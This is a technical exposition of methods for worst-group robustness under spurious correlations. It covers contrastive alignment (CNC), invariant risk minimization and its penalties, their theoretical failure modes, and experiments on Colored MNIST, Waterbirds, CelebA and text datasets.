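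The proof, which Zhang and colleagues give in an appendix, has four steps.

1. Take two groups of the same class and compare their average losses on the training set. Averaging the first group's losses over all pairs, instead of over single images, changes nothing, and the same goes for the second group. The difference between the two averages is therefore the average, over all pairs, of the difference in loss between the two images in a pair.
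2. Both images in a pair have the same label, so their losses can differ only because their scores differ. This difference is at most $C_1 \lVert Wf(x) - Wf(x') \rVert$, which is at most $B\,C_1 \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert$. Averaged over all pairs, it is at most $B\,C_1$ times the alignment loss.
3. The theorem concerns expected losses, and step 2 gives only training averages. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the average of $n$ independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Zhang and colleagues use it to allow each group an error of $C_2\sqrt{2\ln(|\mathcal{G}_y|/\delta)/n_g}$. Two groups together need at most twice the larger of their allowances, which is the second term of the bound.
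4. The class average is a weighted average of the group losses. The gap between the worst group and this average is therefore a weighted average of the gaps between the worst group and each group in the class. Since none of these exceeds the bound, their average does not exceed it either.

A corollary extends the result to all classes, bounding the worst-group loss of the whole model by the overall average loss divided by the share of the rarest class, plus the same two terms. On Waterbirds, where 23% of training images show waterbirds, this division multiplies the average loss by about 4.3. Zhang and colleagues show that the factor can't be smaller in general. With $k$ equally common classes, a loss of 1 on one class and 0 on the others gives an average of $1/k$ and a worst case of 1, however well the groups are aligned.

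### How much the bound guarantees

The sampling term alone makes the bound weak for rare groups. The table shows the size of this term for a loss between 0 and 1, two groups per class and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Class | Smallest group | Training images | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | On land | 56 | 0.73 |
| Landbirds | On water | about 180 | 0.40 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Men | 1,387 | 0.15 |
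| Other hair (CelebA) | Men | about 67,000 | 0.02 |

The ERM model of Zhang and colleagues classified 95.0% of waterbirds on water correctly and 62.6% of waterbirds on land. If the two groups are weighted by their training shares, the error rate is 6.6% for the class and 37.4% for its worst group, a gap of 0.31. Even with zero alignment loss, the theorem's bound would be more than twice this gap. The comparison is rough because the error rate jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant. The first term of the bound is also large. The CNC model's alignment loss on Waterbirds was about 0.60, so if $B$ and $C_1$ are both 1, the two terms add up to 1.33, although no gap can exceed 1 when the loss lies between 0 and 1.

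Some of this slack comes from loose constants. Using the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality and adding the two groups' allowances reduces the 0.73 to about 0.24.

The third step of the proof has a more serious problem. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a model chosen independently of the examples, but here the network has already been fitted to the images being averaged. Sagawa and colleagues' network fitted the Waterbirds training data perfectly, yet still had a 40% test error rate on its worst group. For a group of 56 images, the third step allows a difference of only 0.36. If the inequality applied to trained networks, a difference of 0.40 between training and test error would have a probability below one in ten million. Computing the group averages and the alignment loss on held-out examples would repair the step. Adding a term that grows with the network's flexibility would also repair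 it, but such terms are usually enormous for large networks.

The theorem also limits only the gap between groups. An encoder that gives every image the same vector has an alignment loss of zero, but the classifier must then give every image the same label. On the Waterbirds training set, the most accurate single label is "landbird", which is right for 77% of images and wrong for every waterbird on either background. Worst-group accuracy is then zero, even though there is no gap between the groups within each class. Aligning the groups helps the worst one only if the average loss of the class stays low.

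A simple model shows the two requirements side by side. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses groups with normally distributed features, in the extreme case where the training data contain only the majority groups. There, the worst-group error rises as the classifier's weights line up with the spurious direction and falls as they line up with the core direction. In a symmetric version with two equally common classes, let $c$ be the distance between the class averages along the classifier's score that is due to the core features, and $s$ the distance due to the attribute, both in standard deviations. The error rate is then

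$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{c+s}{2}\right) \text{ for the majority groups,} \qquad \Phi\!\left(-\frac{c-s}{2}\right) \text{ for the minority groups,}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $c = 2$ and $s = 1.5$, the majority error is 4% and the minority error 40%. Removing the attribute's influence ($s = 0$) while keeping $c$ at 2 gives 16% for both. If the same step also halves $c$, both errors are 31%, and if it removes $c$ altogether, they are 50%. Alignment always closes the gap in this model, but how much the minority gains depends on how much of the core signal survives.

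Computing the alignment loss requires group labels, which Zhang and colleagues name as a limitation of their analysis. CNC uses guessed attributes, so the groups it pulls together during training only approximate those in the theorem. It also compares vectors scaled to length one, while the final layer receives them unscaled. Two vectors that point the same way but have lengths 1 and 3 are therefore identical in the contrastive loss, although the distance between them in the theorem is 2.

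### Evidence from coloured digits

Since the guarantee is so weak, the case for alignment rests mostly on experiments. Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of a spurious correlation on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. Each of the five classes consists of two digits, such as 0 and 1, and has an associated colour. They gave a chosen share of the training images the colour of their class, and coloured the other training images and all test images at random.

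Alongside the alignment loss, they estimated the mutual information between the representations and the attribute. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the attribute $a$ from the representation $z$, and averaged over the test set:

$$\hat{I}(A;Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z}\sum_{a} p(a \mid z)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid z)}{p(a)} .$$

Here $Z$ is the set of test representations, $p(a)$ is the frequency of the attribute value and $p(a \mid z)$ is the probability that the regression assigns to it. The estimate is near zero if the regression predicts no better than the overall frequencies. Replacing the attribute with the class label gives $\hat{I}(Y;Z)$. Both estimates measure only the information that a linear classifier can extract, so they could miss an attribute encoded nonlinearly.

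With ordinary training (ERM), a stronger correlation between colour and class went with lower worst-group accuracy, a higher alignment loss, and representations that carried more information about colour and less about the digit. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the networks from one pass over the data to the next, and found that worst-group accuracy was much lower when the representations carried a lot of information about colour, even if they also carried a lot about the class. When colour matched class in 99.5% of training examples, ERM's accuracy was 20.1% on average and 0.0% on the worst group, about what a classifier that uses only colour would score.

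JTT followed the same pattern, although it upweights the first model's mistakes rather than acting on the representations directly. Where it beat ERM at strong correlations, its representations carried much more information about the class than about colour. CNC had the lowest alignment loss throughout and outperformed JTT once the share passed 99%. At 99.9%, only CNC's representations still carried more information about the class than about colour, although JTT's carried slightly more about the class than CNC's did.

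These results fit the theorem, but they don't show that a lower alignment loss causes higher accuracy. Zhang and colleagues changed the training data, and a stronger correlation would make a network rely more on colour, which would both raise the alignment loss and lower worst-group accuracy. The ablation of CNC's sampling rule is a stricter test because it kept the training data fixed.

| Dataset | Sampling rule | Worst-group accuracy | Alignment loss | Information about attribute | Information about class |
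|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Class only | 62.3% | 0.693 | 0.484 | 0.359 |
| Waterbirds | Negatives from any other class | 82.2% | 0.622 | 0.160 | 0.359 |
| Waterbirds | Negatives with the same ERM prediction | 86.1% | 0.667 | 0.016 | 0.350 |
| Waterbirds | Full CNC rule | 88.5% | 0.602 | 0.002 | 0.356 |
| CelebA | Class only | 61.5% | 0.383 | 0.322 | 0.229 |
| CelebA | Negatives from any other class | 79.2% | 0.345 | 0.238 | 0.234 |
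| CelebA | Negatives with the same ERM prediction | 75.0% | 0.337 | 0.213 | 0.208 |
| CelebA | Full CNC rule | 88.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 | 0.244 |

The full rule has the lowest alignment loss and the best worst-group accuracy on both datasets, and class-only sampling is worst on both measures. Alignment loss does not reliably rank the two rules in between. On Waterbirds, choosing negatives by ERM prediction gives a higher alignment loss than choosing them from any other class, but its worst-group accuracy is almost four points higher. The amount of information about the attribute correctly predicts the order of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It fails to do so for the two middle rules on CelebA, perhaps because the rule that carries less information about gender also carries less about hair colour.

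The theorem compares groups within a class, and this restriction also matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested domain-adversarial training, which trains the encoder so that a second network can't predict an image's domain from its representation. This aligns whole domains regardless of class. With the guessed background as the domain, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.4%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training. On CelebA it was 28.1%, compared with 47.7%. Using guessed majority and minority examples as the two domains gave 67.3% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, still far below CNC.

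### Minimizing the alignment loss directly

CNC would not need negatives if alignment were all that mattered. Replacing the contrastive loss with the plain distance between anchors and positives tests this, because it removes the negatives. The table below adds the representation measures to the published accuracies from that test.

| Dataset | Training loss | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Alignment loss | Information about attribute | Information about class |
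|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Distance only | 88.9% | 82.3% | 0.216 | 0.327 | 0.252 |
| Waterbirds | Contrastive (CNC) | 88.5% | 90.9% | 0.602 | 0.002 | 0.356 |
| CelebA | Distance only | 85.9% | 82.3% | 0.259 | 0.159 | 0.200 |
| CelebA | Contrastive (CNC) | 88.8% | 89.9% | 0.300 | 0.145 | 0.244 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss gives better worst-group and average accuracy. In the published Waterbirds figures, however, distance-only training is 0.4 points ahead on worst-group accuracy.

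But the average and worst-group accuracies for distance-only training can't both be right, because the average is lower on both datasets. Average accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than worst-group accuracy on the same test set. The most likely explanation is that the two columns are swapped in these rows. Worst-group accuracy would then be 82.3% on both datasets, with averages of 88.9% on Waterbirds and 85.9% on CelebA, and Zhang and colleagues' conclusion would hold in all four comparisons.

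On this reading, the contrastive loss adds about six points to worst-group accuracy on each dataset. Distance-only training still beats ERM by about 20 points on Waterbirds and 35 on CelebA, though part of that gain probably comes from the balanced batches.

The representation measures don't depend on which interpretation is right, and they show why distance alone is a poor target. On Waterbirds, distance-only training reduced the alignment loss to about a third of CNC's value, but its representations carried far more information about the background than CNC's did, and less about the bird. An encoder can reduce the distance between anchors and positives by bringing all its vectors closer together, both across and within classes. A small difference between backgrounds may remain, and a linear classifier with large weights can still use it. The theorem accounts for this through $B$. Dividing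 every vector by ten and multiplying the classifier's weights by ten leaves the predictions and the bound unchanged, but cuts the alignment loss to a tenth.

Accuracy depends on the distance between groups relative to their distance from the decision boundary. If a waterbird on water lies on the correct side of the boundary at a distance $m$, every waterbird on land within $m$ of it is on the correct side too. Pulling the groups of a class together brings more of the rare group within that distance, but $m$ shrinks if the classes also move closer together. CNC's negatives counteract this by pushing the classes apart without relying on the background.

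## How invariance penalties work and when they miss the stable feature

Invariance penalties require only a label for the *environment* each training example comes from, whereas contrastive sampling requires the example's spurious attribute, or a guess at it. An environment is a subset of the training data, such as the photographs from one country, and the relation between spurious attribute and label may differ between environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries. If 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country and 90% in the other, the link between cows and grass is strong in both but varies, while a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both. Researchers usually shuffle data from different sources together before training, which discards the record of which environment each example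 came from.

### One classifier for all environments

A small regression problem shows what the information is worth. Arjovsky and colleagues let a variable $X_1$ cause $Y$, and let $Y$ cause $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

The environments differ in $\sigma^2$. Within one environment, the best linear prediction from both variables is

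$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2 .$$

The weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 0.09 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2$ is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when it is 20. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $\hat{Y} = X_1$ in every environment. Ordinary training (ERM) on the pooled data puts nearly all the weight on $X_2$, so its error can grow without limit if something disturbs $X_2$ in deployment.

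Minimizing the worst environment's loss does not help here. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under regularity conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environment losses, and every such average favours $X_2$. Group DRO works on Waterbirds because some of the dataset's groups consist of images whose background suggests the wrong label. Environments need not separate out such images, and in the cow example grass goes with cows in both countries.

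*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) looks for a representation $\Phi$ on which one and the same classifier $w$ is optimal in every environment. With $R^e$ for the expected loss, or *risk*, in environment $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w}\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The optimization problem has two levels because checking a single candidate representation $\Phi$ means solving a separate training problem in each environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint holds if inputs with the same representation have the same average label in every environment. In the regression example, $X_1$ satisfies the constraint and $X_2$ does not.

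### The practical penalty IRMv1

Solving the two-level problem exactly takes too much computation for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. The distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier works poorly as a penalty, though it is the obvious choice. Suppose $\Phi$ multiplies $X_2$ by a factor $c$. As $c$ approaches zero, the best classifier needs an ever larger weight to compensate, so the penalty jumps at $c = 0$, the correct solution. The penalty also shrinks toward zero as $c$ grows large.

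They therefore penalize the gradient, which is zero when $w$ is optimal. A loophole remains, since shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ by the same factor lowers the penalty without changing any prediction. To close it they fix $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ output the scores directly. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

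The gradient indicates whether scaling all scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in environment $e$, and therefore whether the model is too cautious or too confident there.

Suppose an image's colour matches its label in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in another, while its shape matches in 75% of cases in both. Under logistic loss, a colour-only model with scores $\pm m$ has the gradient $m(\hat{q} - q_e)$, where $\hat{q}$ is the probability it gives to the colour's label and $q_e$ is the true rate in environment $e$. Training on the pooled data gives $\hat{q} = 0.85$ and $m = 1.73$. The model is therefore overconfident in the first environment, where the gradient is $+0.087$, and underconfident in the second, where it is $-0.087$. A shape-only model gives a probability of 75%, which matches the true rate in both environments, so its gradient is zero in both.

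Summed over the two environments, the colour model's penalty is only 0.015, and its loss is 0.28 lower than the shape model's. The weight $\lambda$ must therefore exceed about 19 for the shape model to have the lower penalised loss. Computing the penalty on a single batch also inflates it, because the noisy gradient is squared. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients of two independent batches, which gives the right value on average.

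IRMv1 relaxes the original IRM problem. It compares the model only with rescaled versions of itself, whereas full IRM compares it with every classifier on the same representation. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a scalar classifier loses nothing compared with a linear classifier of any size, but they leave the nonlinear case open. A finite $\lambda$ also allows some instability in exchange for a lower loss. Finally, the objective is not convex, and a model that gives every input a score of zero always has zero penalty, so training can end in a poor solution.

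### The Colored MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on handwritten digits, in a dataset whose proportions are those of the example above. They built it in three steps:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%. Even a perfect reader of digits is now right only 75% of the time.
3. Colour each image red or green according to the flipped label, with an error rate of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

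Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but is very misleading at test time. The test environment contains the same four combinations of label and colour as the training data, but in different proportions, so this is a subpopulation shift. The table's colour-only row follows from the error rates, and the other figures are from Arjovsky and colleagues.

| Model | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
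|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible digit-only classifier | 75% | 75% |
| Colour-only classifier | 85% | 10% |

ERM behaves much like the colour-only classifier. ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, the most that colour and digit together allow, so it probably also memorized some individual images. IRMv1 comes within about six points of a model given no colour information.

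But that result overstates how well IRMv1 works. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that IRMv1's settings in the original experiment were chosen by accuracy on all three environments, including the test environment, while ERM's were chosen arbitrarily. They reran both methods 100 times with random settings and squared loss, and IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they picked the run that did best on the training objective, its test loss was notably higher than if the model had output zero for every image.

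### Penalties on risks and on feature distributions

Other invariance penalties compare different quantities across environments. V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalizes the variance of the risks. For $E$ environments with mean risk $\bar{R}$, its objective is

$$\sum_e R^e(f) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \big(R^e(f) - \bar{R}(f)\big)^2 .$$

With the proportions used in Colored MNIST, the colour-only model has risks of 0.51 and 0.34 in the two environments, and the digit-only model has a risk of 0.56 in both. V-REx penalizes differences in risk between environments, so it rejects colour if $\lambda$ is large enough. It fails when label noise differs between environments. In the regression problem, the correct predictor $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx penalizes it.

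Three further methods ignore the labels and make the representations themselves look alike across environments. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares similarities within environments with similarities between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(e,e') = \mathbb{E}\,k(z,\tilde{z}) + \mathbb{E}\,k(z',\tilde{z}') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z').$$

Here $z$ and $\tilde{z}$ are representations of random examples from $e$, $z'$ and $\tilde{z}'$ come from $e'$, and $k$ is a measure of similarity that falls with distance. With a suitable $k$, the value is zero only if the two distributions are identical. CORAL compares just the covariance matrices $C_e$ and $C_{e'}$ of the $d$ features, by summing the squared differences between their entries:

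$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_e - C_{e'} \rVert_F^2 .$$

*Domain-adversarial neural networks* (DANN) use the domain-adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues compared with CNC. With $D$ for the network that tries to recognize the environment, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{D}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \;+\; \lambda \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ln D_e(\Phi(x))\big],$$

where $D_e$ is the probability that $D$ gives to the correct environment.

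Matching feature distributions across environments can enforce the wrong invariance, as Arjovsky and colleagues show with the regression problem. The variance of $X_1$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a matching penalty discourages the one feature the model should keep. Colored MNIST shows the opposite error. About half the images are red in every environment, so an encoder that uses only colour has the same feature distribution everywhere and incurs no penalty. Matching the distributions separately within each class would penalise this encoder, because the relationship between colour and label varies between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that this could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, but expect it to fail if the mix of digits also changes between environments.

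### Too few environments

IRM can only reject a feature if its relation to the label changes across the training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments this takes. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core features are normally distributed with mean $y\mu_c$, where $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment. The $d_s$ spurious features are normally distributed with mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ varies between environments. The classifier is trained on some mixture of all these features, with unlimited data from $E$ environments.

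Suppose the mixture is linear, with $E$ training environments and $d_s$ spurious dimensions. If $E > d_s$, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier uses only core features, apart from degenerate cases. If $E \le d_s$ and the environments' spurious feature means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation uses spurious features, satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower risk than the best core-only predictor. IRM then selects a representation that uses spurious features, however much data is available from those environments.

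For example, suppose two spurious features have variance 1, and their means for the positive class are $(1,0)$ in the first environment and $(0,1)$ in the second. Each feature is unstable, but their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$ has mean 0.71 and variance 1 in both environments, so the same classifier on this sum is optimal in both. With equally common classes, the sum alone gives an error rate of 24%, compared with 31% for a single core feature with mean 0.5 and variance 1. If the means in deployment are $(-1,0)$, the sum's error rate rises to 76%, while the core feature's stays at 31%. Adding a third training environment with means $(-1,0)$ would show that the sum is unstable, and no other combination of the two features would be stable across all three.

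Colored MNIST avoids this failure because two environments are enough to expose one spurious attribute. Arjovsky and colleagues derived a requirement that the number of environments grow with the number of input dimensions, but they called it pessimistic because two environments often sufficed in their experiments. Photographs and text may contain hundreds of unstable features, but few datasets come from hundreds of environments.

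The usual reply is that the variety of the environments matters more than their number. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, make this precise for linear models with normally distributed data. They add up the differences between environments in a matrix

$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e<e'} (\mu_e - \mu_{e'})(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})^{\top},$$

which has full rank only if every spurious direction changes between some pair of environments. In the example above the only difference is $(1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to the misleading sum. Full rank again requires at least $d_s+1$ environments, so this analysis does not lower the threshold in general. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in only a few directions.

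Given enough directions, larger differences also reduce the amount of data needed. Let $k$ be the number of core dimensions among $d$ in total, and let $\gamma$ measure how far apart the environments are in their spurious features. The number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2},$$

so doubling $\gamma$ has the same effect as collecting four times as many examples. In synthetic tests by Zhou and colleagues, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features that a method identified correctly from 20% to 100%. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100% in another setting.

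Their tests on coloured digits show less clearly what the penalty contributes. They used a version in which a greyscale model can reach 93%, which is easier than the original. As the difference in colour rates between the environments rose from 0 to 0.8, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84%. But ERM's rose almost as much, from 54% to 76%, so most of IRM's gain came from the better data. IRM was also seven points ahead when the environments did not differ. The penalty has no information about colour in that case, so something else must explain that lead, and perhaps part of the lead elsewhere.

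### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

Adding more environments does not guarantee that an invariance penalty will make a flexible network rely only on core features. Rosenfeld and colleagues allow the features to mix in any nonlinear way that preserves the information, and construct a predictor that looks invariant but isn't. They draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples. The predictor uses only core features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all features, exactly as ERM would.

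With spurious features of variance 1, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_s \min(\varepsilon-1,\ (\varepsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\varepsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. For 1,000 spurious dimensions and $\varepsilon = 1.5$ this is about $3\times10^{-14}$, so no realistic dataset would contain a single such example. The IRMv1 penalty is of the order of $p^2$, also practically zero. Yet in an environment whose spurious mean lies well outside all the balls, the predictor matches ERM on nearly every input. If the spurious correlation is also strongly reversed there, and the training environments resemble one another, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive similar results for V-REx and other alternatives to IRM.

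The theorem shows that such a predictor exists but does not establish whether training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which a representation can memorize. The construction also needs deployment examples far from all the training examples. A pure subpopulation shift produces no such examples if every group occurs in the training data. The failure is more relevant to new cameras, new hospitals and attribute values absent from the training data.

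Another proposed remedy limits how much information the representation may carry. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues suggested in 2021 combining IRM with such an *information bottleneck*, for example a penalty on the variance of the representation. This can remove a spurious feature that adds nothing to accuracy, as when the core features fully determine the label. It is less clear that it helps with either construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues. In the linear one, removing the misleading combination would raise the training loss. In the nonlinear one, the extra information appears on so few training examples that it would barely affect an average over the data.

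### What a single scalar fails to detect

Kamath and colleagues found a problem in IRMv1 itself that appears even with unlimited data and environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first bit represents the digit and differs from $Y$ with probability 0.1. The second represents colour and differs from $Y$ with a probability $\beta_e$ that depends on the environment.

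Let $a$ be the model's score when both bits are $+1$, and $b$ its score when the first is $+1$ and the second $-1$. The opposite inputs get the opposite scores. For squared loss, the IRMv1 gradient is the average of $(\text{score} - Y)\times\text{score}$. Setting it to zero and collecting the terms that contain $\beta_e$ gives

$$\big[0.9a^2 + 0.1b^2 - 0.9a + 0.1b\big] \;+\; \beta_e\,(a-b)\big[1 - 0.8(a+b)\big] = 0 .$$

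The left side is a straight line in $\beta_e$. If it is zero for two environments, it is zero for all of them, so further environments add no constraint. The equation has four solutions:

- $a = b = 0$, which ignores the input;
- $a = b = 0.8$, which uses only the first bit and is the intended solution;
- $a = 0.956$ and $b = 0.294$, which uses both bits;
- $a = 0.294$ and $b = 0.956$, which also uses both bits.

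IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ picks whichever solution has the lowest training loss, which is the third when the training environments have $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $0.25$. The table gives half the squared loss, as in the original.

| Predictor | Training, $\beta = 0.2$ | Training, $\beta = 0.25$ | Test, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
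| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 does worse than ERM at test time, and raising $\lambda$ makes it rely more on the second bit. Full IRM would rule out this solution because the average label for the same bits differs between environments. When both bits are $+1$, it is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When only the first bit is $+1$, it is 0.38 and 0.50. The scores are too high when both bits are $+1$ and too low when only the first is. These errors cancel in the average, so no overall rescaling improves the loss and the IRMv1 penalty is zero.

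The damage in this example is limited to the model's confidence. Every predictor in the table except the zero predictor chooses the label that the first bit indicates, so it is 90% accurate in every environment. The effect was also milder in neural networks trained on a matching version of Colored MNIST, where IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM.

More varied environments help here if they change which solution has the lowest training loss. The intended solution has the lowest loss when the average $\beta_e$ of the training environments lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. This requires colour to be a poor predictor of the label in at least some of the training data. Another remedy would be a penalty that compares the model with nonlinear classifiers, which Arjovsky and colleagues suggested but left to future work.

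Full IRM can also fail, because an invariant predictor's loss can differ between environments. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with a parameter $\theta_e$ between $-1/6$ and $1/3$ and two invariant predictors, whose losses are 0.47 and $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$. If $\theta_e$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second predictor, although the first has the lower worst-case loss.

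### Sampling noise and memorized labels

The exact constraint fails under the sampling noise in real training sets. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments. The first bit is wrong 25% of the time in all three, and the second is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With these exact rates, both full IRM and the scalar version find an invariant predictor. They then changed the rates slightly, as random sampling would, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% for the first bit and 10.5%, 19.5% and 30.2% for the second. The only predictor that still satisfied the scalar version's constraint was the one that always outputs zero.

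A moderate $\lambda$ allows for such deviations, and $\lambda$ can increase with the sample size. But Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. If it is too small, the model keeps using the shortcut, and if it is too large, the penalty pushes the model towards uninformative predictions.

Large networks have the opposite problem, because they satisfy the penalty too easily. For squared loss, the gradient on the training set is the average of $(\text{score} - Y)\times\text{score}$. If the network reproduces every training label exactly, each term is zero, whatever features it uses. For logistic loss, an example classified correctly with a score of size $m$ contributes a gradient of size $m/(1+e^m)$. At $m = 10$ this is about 0.0005, and its square is about $2\times10^{-7}$. V-REx fails in the same way, because when all the risks are near zero, so is their variance. MMD,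 CORAL and DANN do not have this particular weakness, since they compare representations rather than losses.

Group DRO has the same problem, and the strong regularization it needs should help here too. An information bottleneck may also help, because a representation that records each training image individually has to carry a lot of information.

### When the data identify the answer but computing it is hard

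Even with a perfect objective and enough varied data, finding the stable features can take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which exactly one direction in the input is both predictive and stable. This direction is *sparse*, meaning it involves only a few of the input variables, and the algorithm has to find them. They then add one spurious variable equal to $\mu_e Y$ plus noise, with a different $\mu_e$ in each environment. The construction needs only two environments.

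An exhaustive search scores each candidate direction by how well it predicts the label, minus a penalty for any change in its covariance with the label between environments. The number of examples it needs to find the right direction grows polynomially with the problem's size, but its running time grows exponentially. Zhou and colleagues prove that any polynomial-time algorithm for finding this direction would also solve a sparse recovery problem that they assume to be hard.

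The result depends entirely on that assumption. Related problems, such as finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, make the assumption plausible, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from them. The difficulty comes from finding the sparse direction at all, not from the spurious variable. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can fail even when the environments are informative, but not that typical image or text problems are hard.

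The experiments use a simpler setting with 20 features, four of them core. Exhaustive search reached a given accuracy with up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient method. Searching all 4,845 sets of four features is easy, but with 768 features there would be 14 billion sets.

Sparsity can also make the problem easier if there are few enough candidates to check. Reducing the number of core features from eight to three raised the share correctly identified from 73% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues list other favourable conditions, such as when the spurious features' correlation with the label visibly changes between environments but the core features' correlation stays constant. A simple screen can then find the core features. They suggest measuring the difference between each feature's highest and lowest correlation with the label across environments. If these differences are all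 small, they recommend collecting data from more varied environments before blaming the algorithm.

### Tests on text shortcuts

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether IRMv1 works for shortcuts of different origins. It used three text datasets: book reviews that readers found helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and descriptions of thrillers and romances. Each shortcut's correlation with the label differed in strength between the two training environments and reversed at test time.

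- **Label-generated.** The label determines a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", which the researchers insert before common words like "the". The word matches the label in 70% and 90% of training examples and never at test time. They also replaced 20% of the training labels with wrong ones.
- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word misreports the hidden variable in 1% and 10% of training examples and always at test time.
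- **Selection bias.** The researchers keep or drop texts according to whether some existing property, such as length, goes with the label. It does in 70% and 90% of the training texts they keep and in none of the test texts.

A frozen language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers, and ERM and IRMv1 each trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. The table gives test accuracy with the shortcut reversed, first for ERM and then for IRMv1.

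| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 did better in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points. On data with the shortcut intact, it did worse by 2 to 12 points. Its advantage vanished when the shortcut was equally strong in the two environments, as the theory predicts, and grew as the difference in strength increased.

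These figures need some caution, because Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed. A developer would not normally have such data, although nearby values usually gave similar results. In their published results from that search, ERM also beat every IRMv1 setting in all twelve confounding trials, which contradicts the confounding row above. The design also favours IRM, because there is essentially one shortcut, its strength differs by construction, and a linear classifier with 768 inputs cannot memorize tens of thousands of texts. The tests are therefore weak evidence about networks trained in full. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on sentence pairs in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres, and more when researchers built them around a known bias.

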